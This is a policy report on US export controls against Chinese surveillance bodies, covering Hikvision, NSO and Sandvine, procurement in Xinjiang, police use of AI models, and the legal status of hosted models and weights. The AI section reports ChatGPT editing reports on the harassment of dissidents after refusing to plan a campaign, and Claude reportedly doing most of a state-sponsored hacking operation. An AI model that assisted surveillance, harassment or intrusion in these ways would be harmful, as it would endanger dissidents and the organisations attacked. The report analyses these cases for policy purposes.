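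Rented computing raises a different problem because no goods change hands. Burke and colleagues found marketing material in which Hikvision and Dahua offer customers outside China networked surveillance that uses Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Hikvision's website also described how to run its video platform on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision, and Amazon did not comment on the record. These examples show a listed company still selling products that run on American computers five years or more after it lost the right to buy those computers freely, but they don't show the Xinjiang police using American computing power.

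The practice extends to AI models. Burke and colleagues found a procurement notice in which the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a government-backed research body, sought $280,000 worth of OpenAI services through Azure. OpenAI said it does not support access from China. The institute isn't a police body and the notice does not show that it got the service, but it sought a kind of access that the 2019 rule was not written to cover. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, argues that existing export controls have failed to deal with cloud computing and digital services in particular.

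### What the police had already built

The listing also came late, which limited what it could deny. The Xinjiang police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data on residents and flags people for questioning or detention. Kang traces its software to Landasoft, a Shanghai company that had been selling IBM's i2 police analysis program. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. By 2015 Landasoft was offering the police its own product, and a project manager wrote in a leaked email that the platform was "developed based on i2". In one week of 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them.

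By October 2019 the police therefore had a Chinese copy of the most important American program. Landasoft was not among the eight companies listed that month. American database and server software was harder to copy, and engineers told the AP that it had been irreplaceable when the police built the system. But the police had already installed it. A licence requirement leaves installed software in place but makes updates and replacements harder to get, which may be why maintenance contracts with third parties are so common.

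### Hikvision's withdrawal

Listing could also have worked by changing what the companies were willing to sell. Reuters (2024) reports that Hikvision, the clearest case, told the Shenzhen stock exchange in December 2024 that the five subsidiaries had ended their contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang. The contracts had begun in 2017 and included at least ten years of maintenance, so Hikvision gave up work it could have kept.

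The timing is consistent with listing having had an effect, particularly the 2023 listing of the subsidiaries by name, which came 21 months before the announcement. But the contracts may have ended for other reasons. Many Chinese local governments are short of money, and a long maintenance contract with a customer that pays late is not worth much. Ending the contracts also doesn't remove the cameras, since another contractor can service them.

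Hikvision's earlier assurances also give reason for caution. In July 2022 it said it had stopped equipping cameras with software that could identify ethnic minorities. Yet that December, Chengmai County in Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision face recognition able to detect Uyghurs, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). The surveillance research firm IPVM found more than a dozen Hikvision job advertisements that barred Uyghurs from applying for work inside a paramilitary police base in Xinjiang, and others for large surveillance projects in the region. Hikvision deleted the advertisements after IPVM asked about them.

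The Yanqi school signed its contract two months before Hikvision announced its withdrawal, and the work was due to finish three months after the announcement. Hikvision may not have been a party to that contract, since a local installer can buy its terminals from a distributor. If it was not, its withdrawal from five contracts in Xinjiang did not remove its products from the region. Its sales to Chinese public bodies, including the police, were still growing in the first half of 2026.

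### Sandvine and NSO Group

Sandvine, then based in Canada, makes equipment that lets internet providers inspect and manage traffic, which governments can also use to block websites and watch dissidents. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it to the Entity List in February 2024 for its part in mass web monitoring and censorship, then removed it eight months later. *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (BIS, 2024) explains that Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more. It had also replaced its leaders, created a committee to vet sales and promised to monitor misuse in the countries where it stayed.

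No other listed surveillance company has changed so much so quickly. Sandvine had hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to identify reforms and argue its case to officials, so the changes were partly negotiated in exchange for removal. In *Proceed with caution* (2024), the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the changes but warned that it was too early to know whether they would last, and that BIS should not make early removal a habit. BIS said it would monitor Sandvine's commitments, but it gave up its main means of enforcing them when it removed the company. It could list Sandvine again by a majority vote.

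NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that gives government customers control of a target's phone. BIS listed it in November 2021 over the use of its spyware against journalists, activists and officials. *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, says lenders had extended the company roughly $500 million. *Spyware maker NSO Group confirms acquisition by US investors* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reports that NSO confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had taken control for tens of millions of dollars. Stars and Stripes (2025) attributes significant financial damage to the listing, but a separate American order had effectively barred the US government from buying Pegasus, and its effect is hard to distinguish from the listing's.

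Financial damage had a clearer effect on NSO's ownership than on its behavior. The new owners appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as chairman while the company was seeking removal from the list. In its next transparency report, NSO promised to respect human rights but, unlike in earlier reports, did not disclose how many customers it had rejected, suspended or dropped over abuses, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (2026). SpyLedger (2026), a database of spyware companies, recorded NSO as still on the Entity List in June 2026.

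Sandvine could reform because it could drop dozens of governments and still sell traffic-management equipment to ordinary internet providers in democracies. It also depended on American technology and on Western customers who would rather not deal with a listed supplier. NSO's product is for secret surveillance, so abusive buyers are harder to cut out of its business, although it wants American customers enough to keep lobbying. Hikvision earns most of its revenue in China and has no obvious way to refuse Chinese police without angering the state that controls its home market.

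A police bureau doesn't face these pressures, because it doesn't sell to Western customers, borrow from Western banks or need foreign investors. Its budget comes from the state that ordered the surveillance. It could in theory ask for removal from the Entity List, but it would have to stop doing what its superiors require, and it would only regain the right to buy products that resellers already supply. If listing changes conduct at all, it probably does so through commercial vendors that rely on Western customers or financing.

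Even after Sandvine leaves a country, surveillance there may not fall, because the government can turn to a supplier like Geedge Networks. This Chinese company sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) uses leaked internal Geedge data to describe a monitoring system that combines internet traffic with location data. According to The Journal, Chinese companies provide surveillance technology to at least 150 countries, including censorship firewalls in Pakistan.

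### Surveillance in Xinjiang since the listing

There is no yearly measure of surveillance in Xinjiang, so researchers count purchases. The most useful starting point is ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which examined about 76,000 government notices about surveillance purchases across China from 2004 to May 2020. The newest count, by Kondi (2026) in *Monitoring the Frontier*, draws on more than 300,000 government and company records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

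Kondi's team searched for 165 Chinese terms such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged contracts that contained at least two. Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, reports 368 flagged contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which named a police bureau as the buyer. The leading suppliers were Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, a local company, with 14 contracts; China Mobile's regional branch, with 10; and CCS Public Information Industry, with 7.

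None of those three was on the October 2019 list, and together they hold 31 of the 368 contracts, about 8%, so the market is spread across many suppliers. BIS can list a large manufacturer, but the companies that win contracts are often local installers and telecoms branches that can offer many brands of camera. Kondi concludes that the state's buyers use procurement networks designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls.

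These counts cannot show whether surveillance rose or fell. ChinaFile and C4ADS searched different records with different methods, and authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts, as C4ADS acknowledges. A drop in published contracts after 2019 could mean that surveillance fell, that authorities became more secretive, or that the police had finished buying cameras and moved on to maintaining them.

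Other evidence points to continued expansion. Kondi describes a growing network of data centres in Xinjiang that hold medical, school, court and administrative records. Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia AI chips in data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Kondi cites, though those centres may serve many customers besides the police. A UN expert on freedom of assembly has called China an extreme case of widespread surveillance, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

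The authorities gradually closed the most visible internment camps in 2019 and 2020, around the time of the listing. Kondi, following research by the scholar Adrian Zenz and others, calls this a change of tactics, so the closures are not evidence that American pressure worked. Officials replaced mass detention with a more dispersed system of forced labour. Surveillance may matter more to this system because it relies on tracking people outside camps.

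Research on why Chinese officials buy these tools suggests that denying American parts would not greatly reduce demand. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that less unrest followed. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software and were more likely to export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest at home.

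Neither study tests the effect of the Entity List. But if police contracts help Chinese companies improve their products, a restriction on American inputs can set those companies back only if it outweighs the benefit of their own government's orders. Kondi sees a shift to Chinese suppliers under way in Xinjiang, where more tenders now express a preference for Huawei and other Chinese brands, and some require Chinese products.

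The listing may still have made surveillance more expensive or slower. BIS listed police bureaus in Xinjiang but not those in most other provinces, so a researcher could compare what the two groups paid for similar servers before and after 2019, how long delivery took and how often they settled for a weaker product. If Xinjiang's bureaus did worse on these measures relative to the others after 2019, the listing hindered them. The comparison would be imperfect, because Xinjiang bought much of its system earlier than other regions and its police may publish fewer records.

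### Complicity and signalling

Supporters of listing can reply that it had purposes besides reducing surveillance, such as keeping American companies from taking part in it. On this view, an American company should not help the police in Kashgar track Uyghurs even if a Chinese company would do the same work instead. Burke and colleagues report that Gulbahar Haitiwaji, a Uyghur woman whom the authorities held in camps for more than two years, made this case to Congress in 2023, urging it to stop American companies from being complicit.

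The opposing view is that selling ordinary products raises little moral concern. Eric Hirschhorn, who oversaw export controls under Obama, asked the AP whether the United States should refuse to sell China computers because one in 10,000 might store data about a dissident. His objection is reasonable for computers sold to the general public, but much weaker for sales to a named police bureau, where the seller knows who will use the product and roughly what for. Listing prohibits sales of this second kind.

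The US can avoid complicity in surveillance even if surveillance grows, so that aim needs a separate test, which is how much American technology, and especially direct American help, still reaches listed bodies. The listing achieved something by that standard, because Nvidia and Intel ended their joint work with the largest camera companies, and that kind of help is harder to resell than a chip. Resellers continued to supply the products, but a manufacturer that does not know where its processor ends up is less complicit than one that helps a camera company install it. The US government has been less consistent. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Twenty former officials and security experts criticised the decision, arguing that the chips would reach Chinese military and intelligence services.

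Listing is also meant to warn other vendors and their investors. When BIS listed NSO, Amnesty International's *US blacklisting of NSO Group recognizes spyware abuses* called it a day of reckoning for the company's investors. The company's later sale for a small fraction of what lenders had put in suggests heavy losses. BIS officials said Sandvine's removal showed that the list could shape corporate behaviour. Such a warning matters most for companies not yet on the list, and researchers would need to know whether they turned down business because of what happened to the others.

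The evidence on that test is mixed. After listings, American suppliers cut ties with many unlisted Chinese customers, but apparently mainly because they feared future restrictions. In 2024 Western Digital, an American maker of hard drives, promoted its partnership with the Chinese surveillance company Uniview at a police trade show. This was five years after the United States had listed Hikvision over rights abuses, and months before it listed Uniview on similar grounds. Seagate promoted its drives to Chinese police in 2025. Both companies say they comply with the law. They seem to have treated the Entity List as a set of names to avoid rather than a warning about selling to police.

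## What do state security bodies use frontier models for, and what would replace them?

In the documented cases, Chinese security bodies have used American AI models mainly to write and edit documents, which Chinese models can also do. Denying them frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would therefore do little to hinder everyday policing today. It might matter more for hacking and for long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. Most of the evidence comes from reports by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, on users it has banned.

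### Plans for watching Uyghur travellers and critics abroad

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes several users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT to help write a general proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officers when people the police classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The user did not ask for help building it. OpenAI banned the account but mentions no refusal, so ChatGPT probably helped with the text. OpenAI could not establish whether any government body ever used such a tool.

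The user needed ChatGPT for the pitch, but a language model would add little to the tool itself. Matching a booking against a police file is a database search, and the police platform in Xinjiang was already flagging thousands of residents in 2017, five years before ChatGPT existed.

Another user asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a social-media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Here too, the user did not use ChatGPT to do any of the monitoring.

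Other users tried to research particular people. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. A third user asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including news about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. OpenAI compares this kind of use to an ordinary internet search.

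### "Cyber special operations"

The most detailed case, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), concerns a single account that OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. This user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to harass and silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than a hundred tactics. Operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian. Others had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic who apparently lived in the United States.

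In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six parts, including negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, and accusations that she had far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to advise on it. The operators went ahead without its help, and at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish the text.

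They may have used Chinese AI instead. One of the user's monthly reports mentioned provincial teams trying out DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, an openly available image-recognition model. OpenAI could not confirm this. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the campaign against Takaichi probably ran on locally hosted Chinese models, but OpenAI's published text supports only the weaker claim that the operators ran it without ChatGPT.

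The campaign had little visible effect. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The user also recorded that their unit had published more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments.

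Better writing would probably not have changed those numbers much. In the same publication, OpenAI describes a Russian network that generated seven posts from a single prompt, six of which OpenAI found on X under different accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since one model wrote all six at once, the difference in reach must have come mostly from the accounts, which an influence operation would keep if it lost access to the best model.

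The law-enforcement case also shows a limit of relying on a model's refusals. ChatGPT declined to plan the attack on Takaichi, but it edited reports about the harassment of dissidents, because editing a document looks harmless. A rule based on the customer, like the Entity List, would cover both requests, just as the 2019 listing covers office printers as well as servers. But OpenAI learned about these operations only because the user kept typing them into ChatGPT, and it would have learned nothing if it had blocked the user from the start.

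### Later cases, and cases outside China

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups of accounts. OpenAI thinks one belonged to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Its staff asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks but helped them edit work reports. They also asked for code to automate logins across several social media platforms.

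The other group used vocabulary typical of Chinese public security work, though OpenAI could not identify the institution behind it. These users asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them, analyse videos in bulk and send risk alerts. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, similar to what an officer could have found in a textbook, but did not explain how to collect the data.

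The evidence from other countries is about influence campaigns, and the link to a security service is weaker. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind a fake research centre that operated in Latin America. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

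OpenAI did not attribute the Russian campaign to a specific organisation, but it saw possible connections to the successors of a network once run by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, writes that the network has reportedly come under the control of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. If both links are real, an intelligence service was using ChatGPT, but neither is certain.

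An Iranian group that OpenAI banned at the same time invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. It used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest ratings it had published. They were more successful than the Chinese campaigns, but OpenAI concluded that they closely resembled operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. They succeeded through real employees and editors who did not know whom they were dealing with.

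Internal paperwork is a recurring use. A Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in June 2025 used ChatGPT to write its own performance review, according to the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS (2025).

### How much one company can see

OpenAI describes its October 2025 cases as a "limited snapshot" and says they looked like the work of individual users, not of institutions that had adopted ChatGPT. The snapshot is probably also skewed towards work on documents, because an officer who pastes in a status report on harassing dissidents has nearly identified himself, while one who asks for help with a database query looks like any other programmer. The true share of technical work may therefore be higher than the cases suggest. OpenAI also cannot see what the same people do with models they run on their own computers.

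Users may also have exaggerated. Much of what OpenAI knows about the Chinese operations comes from reports that the user was preparing for superiors, and a unit that wants more money has reason to inflate its achievements. OpenAI checked some claims against public posts and found close matches, including rare hashtags, but it could not prove or disprove the rest.

It is also unclear why these users risked using an American service. OpenAI blocks access from China, so they had to disguise their location, and every prompt left a record with a foreign company. OpenAI says it does not know the reason. They may have wanted better quality, or they may have wanted to get around censorship, because Chinese models often avoid the subjects that political police work on. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, tested models with 200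 politically sensitive images. Alibaba's Qwen showed signs of censorship on every measure in the study, even when accessed through an American hosting company. A police analyst who wants a plain summary of posts about Tiananmen might get a better one from ChatGPT. If that is the reason, police units could have a Chinese developer remove the restrictions for them.

### Chinese police already use Chinese models

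Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese police forces began announcing that they had adopted DeepSeek. Ryan and colleagues found that Hangzhou had added R1 to its "City Brain", a system that combines citywide data and that the police also use. The police of Weiyuan County in Gansu, one of China's poorer provinces, said in February 2025 that their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments, to predict trends and control prisoners more precisely.

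These are the adopters' own claims. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reason to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities may be only marketing. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that most police applications were still pilots and that police used DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. That would match what OpenAI saw on its own service. But the paper's source for how police use DeepSeek is Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State*, which came out in 2024, before R1 existed. The book can support the paper's point that Chinese policing depends heavily on manpower, but not its claim about DeepSeek.

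A procurement document is better evidence, because it commits a buyer to spend money. In July 2026 the police in Shanghai's Minhang district published a tender for three AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) and a platform to manage them. The budget was RMB 1.38 million, roughly $200,000. One agent answers officers' questions about internal notices and software. Another builds profiles of new recruits and suggests suitable posts. The third helps catch ticket touts by combining the output of an existing video-recognition system with records of past offenders, ranking the alerts and writing a report on where and when each person operates.

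The Minhang police also require all three agents to work inside the police network without relying on outside internet services, and to call language models that the Shanghai police host on their own platform. The tender rules out imported products and requires the software to run on Chinese-made servers or systems. It names no model, but these conditions exclude ChatGPT and every other hosted American model. If other police forces buy on similar terms, as the national push for domestic technology suggests, an American ban would forbid sales that the police have already ruled out.

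Researchers are also working on more ambitious systems. Zhang and Cai (2026), of Huawei and the Guangdong provincial police, propose an early-warning system built on a large model in *基于大模型的公安智能预警系统研究与应用* ("Research and application of a large-model-based intelligent early-warning system for public security"). The system would combine many kinds of data and model chains of events to judge fine differences in risk. The abstract does not mention Uyghurs, but the system is the same general kind of product as the "inflow warning model", and it has a Chinese supplier.

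iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since October 2019, is one of the main suppliers. It built Shanghai's "206 System", which reviews evidence in criminal cases and advises on whether to arrest a suspect, and launched it in the year of its listing. An iFlytek subsidiary was still maintaining the system in August 2025. By October 2024, 89 courts and other judicial bodies had deployed the company's own language model, Spark, according to Ryan and colleagues. Seven years on the list have not stopped iFlytek from selling language models to the Chinese justice system.

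Minority languages are the clearest weakness of Chinese models. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because there are too few speakers to make a good model profitable. The state is funding such models instead. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, founded in 2023, develops models in those four languages and wants to use them for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto servers with Huawei's AI chips. If American models read Uyghur or Tibetan much better than Chinese models do, denying them to Chinese security bodies would slow surveillance of Uyghurs and Tibetans more than that of anyone else in China, at least until the state's own models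 improve.

### When the best model matters

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best hosted models, which are American. This gap matters little for tasks such as summarising intercepted messages, where a more capable model adds almost nothing once the summaries are accurate. It matters more for tasks such as hacking, where the user has to stay ahead of an opponent. A hacker using last spring's model may find only flaws that defenders using this autumn's model have already fixed.

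| Task | Documented example | What denial would probably take away |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | Status reports, the Uyghur "inflow" proposal | Almost nothing |
| Translating and summarising | Daily news digests | Little in Chinese or English, possibly more in Uyghur or Tibetan |
| Sorting and flagging people or posts in bulk | The Minhang tout-spotting agent | Almost nothing, since police run these systems on their own networks |
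| Writing software | Code to automate social media logins | Some speed, more on large projects |
| Long independent work by agents | Few public cases | Possibly a good deal |
| Hacking | Phishing and malware | Possibly the most |

Police also adopt models more slowly than developers release them. The Minhang tender allows several weeks for bidding and eight months for the work after the contract is signed. In late 2025 the law-enforcement user mentioned Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had released in September 2024 and had since followed with a newer version. Police units that choose to run year-old models would lose little if they were denied the newest ones. For them, the gap between hosted and open-weight models is smaller than the gap between open-weight models and what they have installed.

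In hacking, a model has reportedly carried out most of an operation itself, whereas ChatGPT had mostly been used to edit reports about operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and notes that malicious users increasingly combine several companies' models. The strongest public case comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded and Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work.

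Models that can work unsupervised for weeks could eventually change ordinary policing as well. According to the law-enforcement user, one province employed 300 people on influence operations alone, and Cheung and Lau describe local police work as extraordinarily labour-intensive. A model that could reliably run fake accounts, follow a list of targets and write up the results would replace much of that labour. Small differences in reliability also add up over long tasks. A model that makes a serious mistake in 2% of steps will complete fifty steps without one only about a third of the time, compared with about 60% of the time for a model that makes one in 1% of steps. So the case for denial is stronger for what agents may soon do than for anything OpenAI has documented the police doing, but denial would help only until an open-weight model became reliable enough.

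### A camera chip and a downloaded model

Hikvision had more trouble replacing American parts than a police force would have replacing ChatGPT. Every camera needs its own processor, so the company had to keep buying them, and switching to a different processor usually means redesigning the circuit board and rewriting software. Hikvision managed with stockpiles, foreign-made parts and intermediaries. A police force that loses ChatGPT can switch its paperwork to DeepSeek in an afternoon, and it needs to download the model only once to copy it to every station.

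Hosted models are easier to withhold than chips in one respect, because users cannot stockpile a model's answers, whereas Hikvision could stockpile chips before its listing took effect. Denial would therefore hurt a security body most if it had built its daily work around a hosted model, as many Western companies have. Judging by the Minhang tender, the Shanghai police are avoiding this dependence by building a system that no outside company can switch off.

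The substitutes depend on chips, however. A police force that hosts its own model must supply the computing power that OpenAI would otherwise provide. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* identifies a shortage of computing infrastructure in many parts of China as a bottleneck for AI in government services. Chinese developers need far more computing power to train the models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's CSET, examines the Chinese military's purchases of commercial language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others, and notes that developers trained many of them on American-designed chips.

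Chip controls could therefore slow the next generation of substitutes, which a ban on hosted models would not do by itself. They would do much less to restrict the models that police have already downloaded, because running one for a few hundred officers takes a modest number of processors, and Huawei's chips are an alternative to American ones. In a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found that organisations tied to the Chinese military were seeking and using Huawei chips. American processors still reach listed buyers.

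## Do export controls reach a model that is used over the internet?

Export controls mostly do not reach a model used over the internet. American export law bars a developer from sending a listed police force a private copy of its model, but generally lets the developer answer the same force's questions online. A November 2026 BIS rule extended licensing to some rented computing power. It applies to large numbers of American chips outside the United States, so it does not cover the small amounts of computing a police force would use or data centres on American soil.

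### Why renting out a computer is not an export

The EAR define an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States, whether physically or as a file. An item is a commodity, software, or "technology", meaning technical information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Entity List's licence requirement applies only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers an item, and a transfer can include putting it to a new use within the same foreign country.

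A cloud company that rents out a server in Virginia does none of these things, because the server stays where it is and the customer gets only the results of the computation. BIS adopted this view in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agency likewise reasoned that a company hosting software on an American server did not export it by letting foreigners use it through a browser, as long as they could not download it and received no code, software licence key or controlled technology.

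The mention of a licence key does not seem to cover hosted AI models, although developers give each API customer a key. A software licence key unlocks a copy of a program that the customer already holds, whereas an API key only identifies the customer's account to the provider and is useless without the provider's computers.

BIS had a good practical reason for its position. If each foreign login were an export, a cloud company would have to check every customer's licensing status each time that customer ran a program. The position is weak because it depends only on who holds the item, and a customer who wants a job done may not care about holding anything.

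### Three ways for Hikvision to get a model

Suppose Hikvision wants an American language model to write incident reports for its police customers.

Hikvision could download an open-weight model from a public website. The download needs no licence because published software and technology fall outside the EAR, even though Hikvision's entry covers everything subject to the regulations. Material counts as published only if anyone can get it and is free to pass it on. If a developer made each downloader promise to keep the weights private, the weights would not be published, and the developer would need a licence to give them to Hikvision.

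Hikvision could instead ask a developer for a copy of a closed model to run on its own machines in Hangzhou. Sending the weights there would be an export, as sending a chip would be. The developer would have to apply to BIS for a license, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

The third way is for Hikvision to open an API account and send requests to a model that runs in Virginia. The model's answers go back to Hikvision, but its weights stay in Virginia. Under the interpretation BIS gave in 2009 and 2014, this does not export the model, so the Entity List does not require a licence, however many requests Hikvision sends. The presumptions of denial in Hikvision's entry have no effect here, because they apply only to licence applications.

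One weakness in this result is that many AI products now include a program that runs on the customer's own computer, such as a coding agent, and sending that program to Hikvision in Hangzhou is an export of software. If the developer offers the program free to everyone, it probably counts as published and needs no licence, but if only paying customers can get it, sending it to Hikvision requires one. Withholding the program would inconvenience Hikvision very little, because an engineer can write a basic substitute in an hour.

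The other weak point is the model's answer, which does leave the United States. A summary of intercepted messages is not "technology" under the regulations. Detailed instructions for making an image sensor might be, and if they were not already public, sending them to a listed firm could need a licence. BIS has generally treated the customer, rather than the cloud company, as the exporter of whatever the customer produces on rented machines. That reasoning is less convincing when the provider's own model writes the text. But treating answers as exports would at most cover engineering help, not the status reports and monitoring proposals that Chinese security users asked ChatGPT to write.

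A customer that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a weaker model, a method called distillation. The customer can then move part of the stronger model's ability abroad without receiving any of its weights.

### The control on model weights

For a short time, the United States had an export control written specifically for AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published what is known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly concerned the worldwide sale of AI chips, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also describes a new control, classified as 4E091, on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that few models, if any, had passed at the time. Open-weight models were exempt.

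Unlike the Entity List, the control on model weights under 4E091 could require a licence for exports to any destination, whoever the recipient was, although the rule exempted many transfers within companies based in the United States and close allies. BIS also wanted to stop foreign companies from getting around the control by training such models on rented American computers. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* therefore included a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must look into, about renting out computing power to train a model whose weights would fall under 4E091. Even this control covered only copies of a model, so it did not restrict ordinary questions and answers.

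Exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion rule. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. 4E091 stayed in the regulations without effect for eighteen months. The rule of November 2026 formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

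Even without 4E091, the Entity List still covers closed weights, at least on the most natural reading. American weights with no classification of their own would normally be EAR99, and the 2019 entries cover EAR99 items too. BIS evidently considered weights to be technology, since the letter E in 4E091 marks a technology entry. One could argue that weights are not an item at all. The regulations define software as programs, which consist of instructions, while weights are numbers that a program reads. Weights also don't look much like technical information in the ordinary sense. But no developer is likely to risk prosecution by sending weights to the Xinjiang police on that theory.

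Removing 4E091 gave up control over recipients who are not on the Entity List, such as the Shanghai police. An American developer could send closed weights to an unlisted company in China without a licence, unless it knew that the weights were going on to a listed body or another rule applied. This gap is more serious for weights than for chips, because a single recipient can make unlimited copies of weights. The January 2025 rule had also added a foreign direct product rule that could bring weights made abroad with American technology under the EAR. Without 4E091, it is much harder for the United States to control a closed model that a foreign company trains abroad.

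In practice, the lack of an export control on model weights has only a modest effect for now, because the leading American developers do not release their best weights and the police have so far used hosted models. The case for a weight control rests mostly on the risk of theft and on the possibility that developers' business models will change.

### How the November 2026 rule works

Chinese companies had long been able to rent chips that they could not buy. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to that company's office in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule ended. But if a Japanese data centre bought the same chips and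 rented them to the Chinese company, the 2009 opinion meant that nobody needed a licence for the rental.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), one think-tank fellow said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS issued the rule without prior public comment but is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

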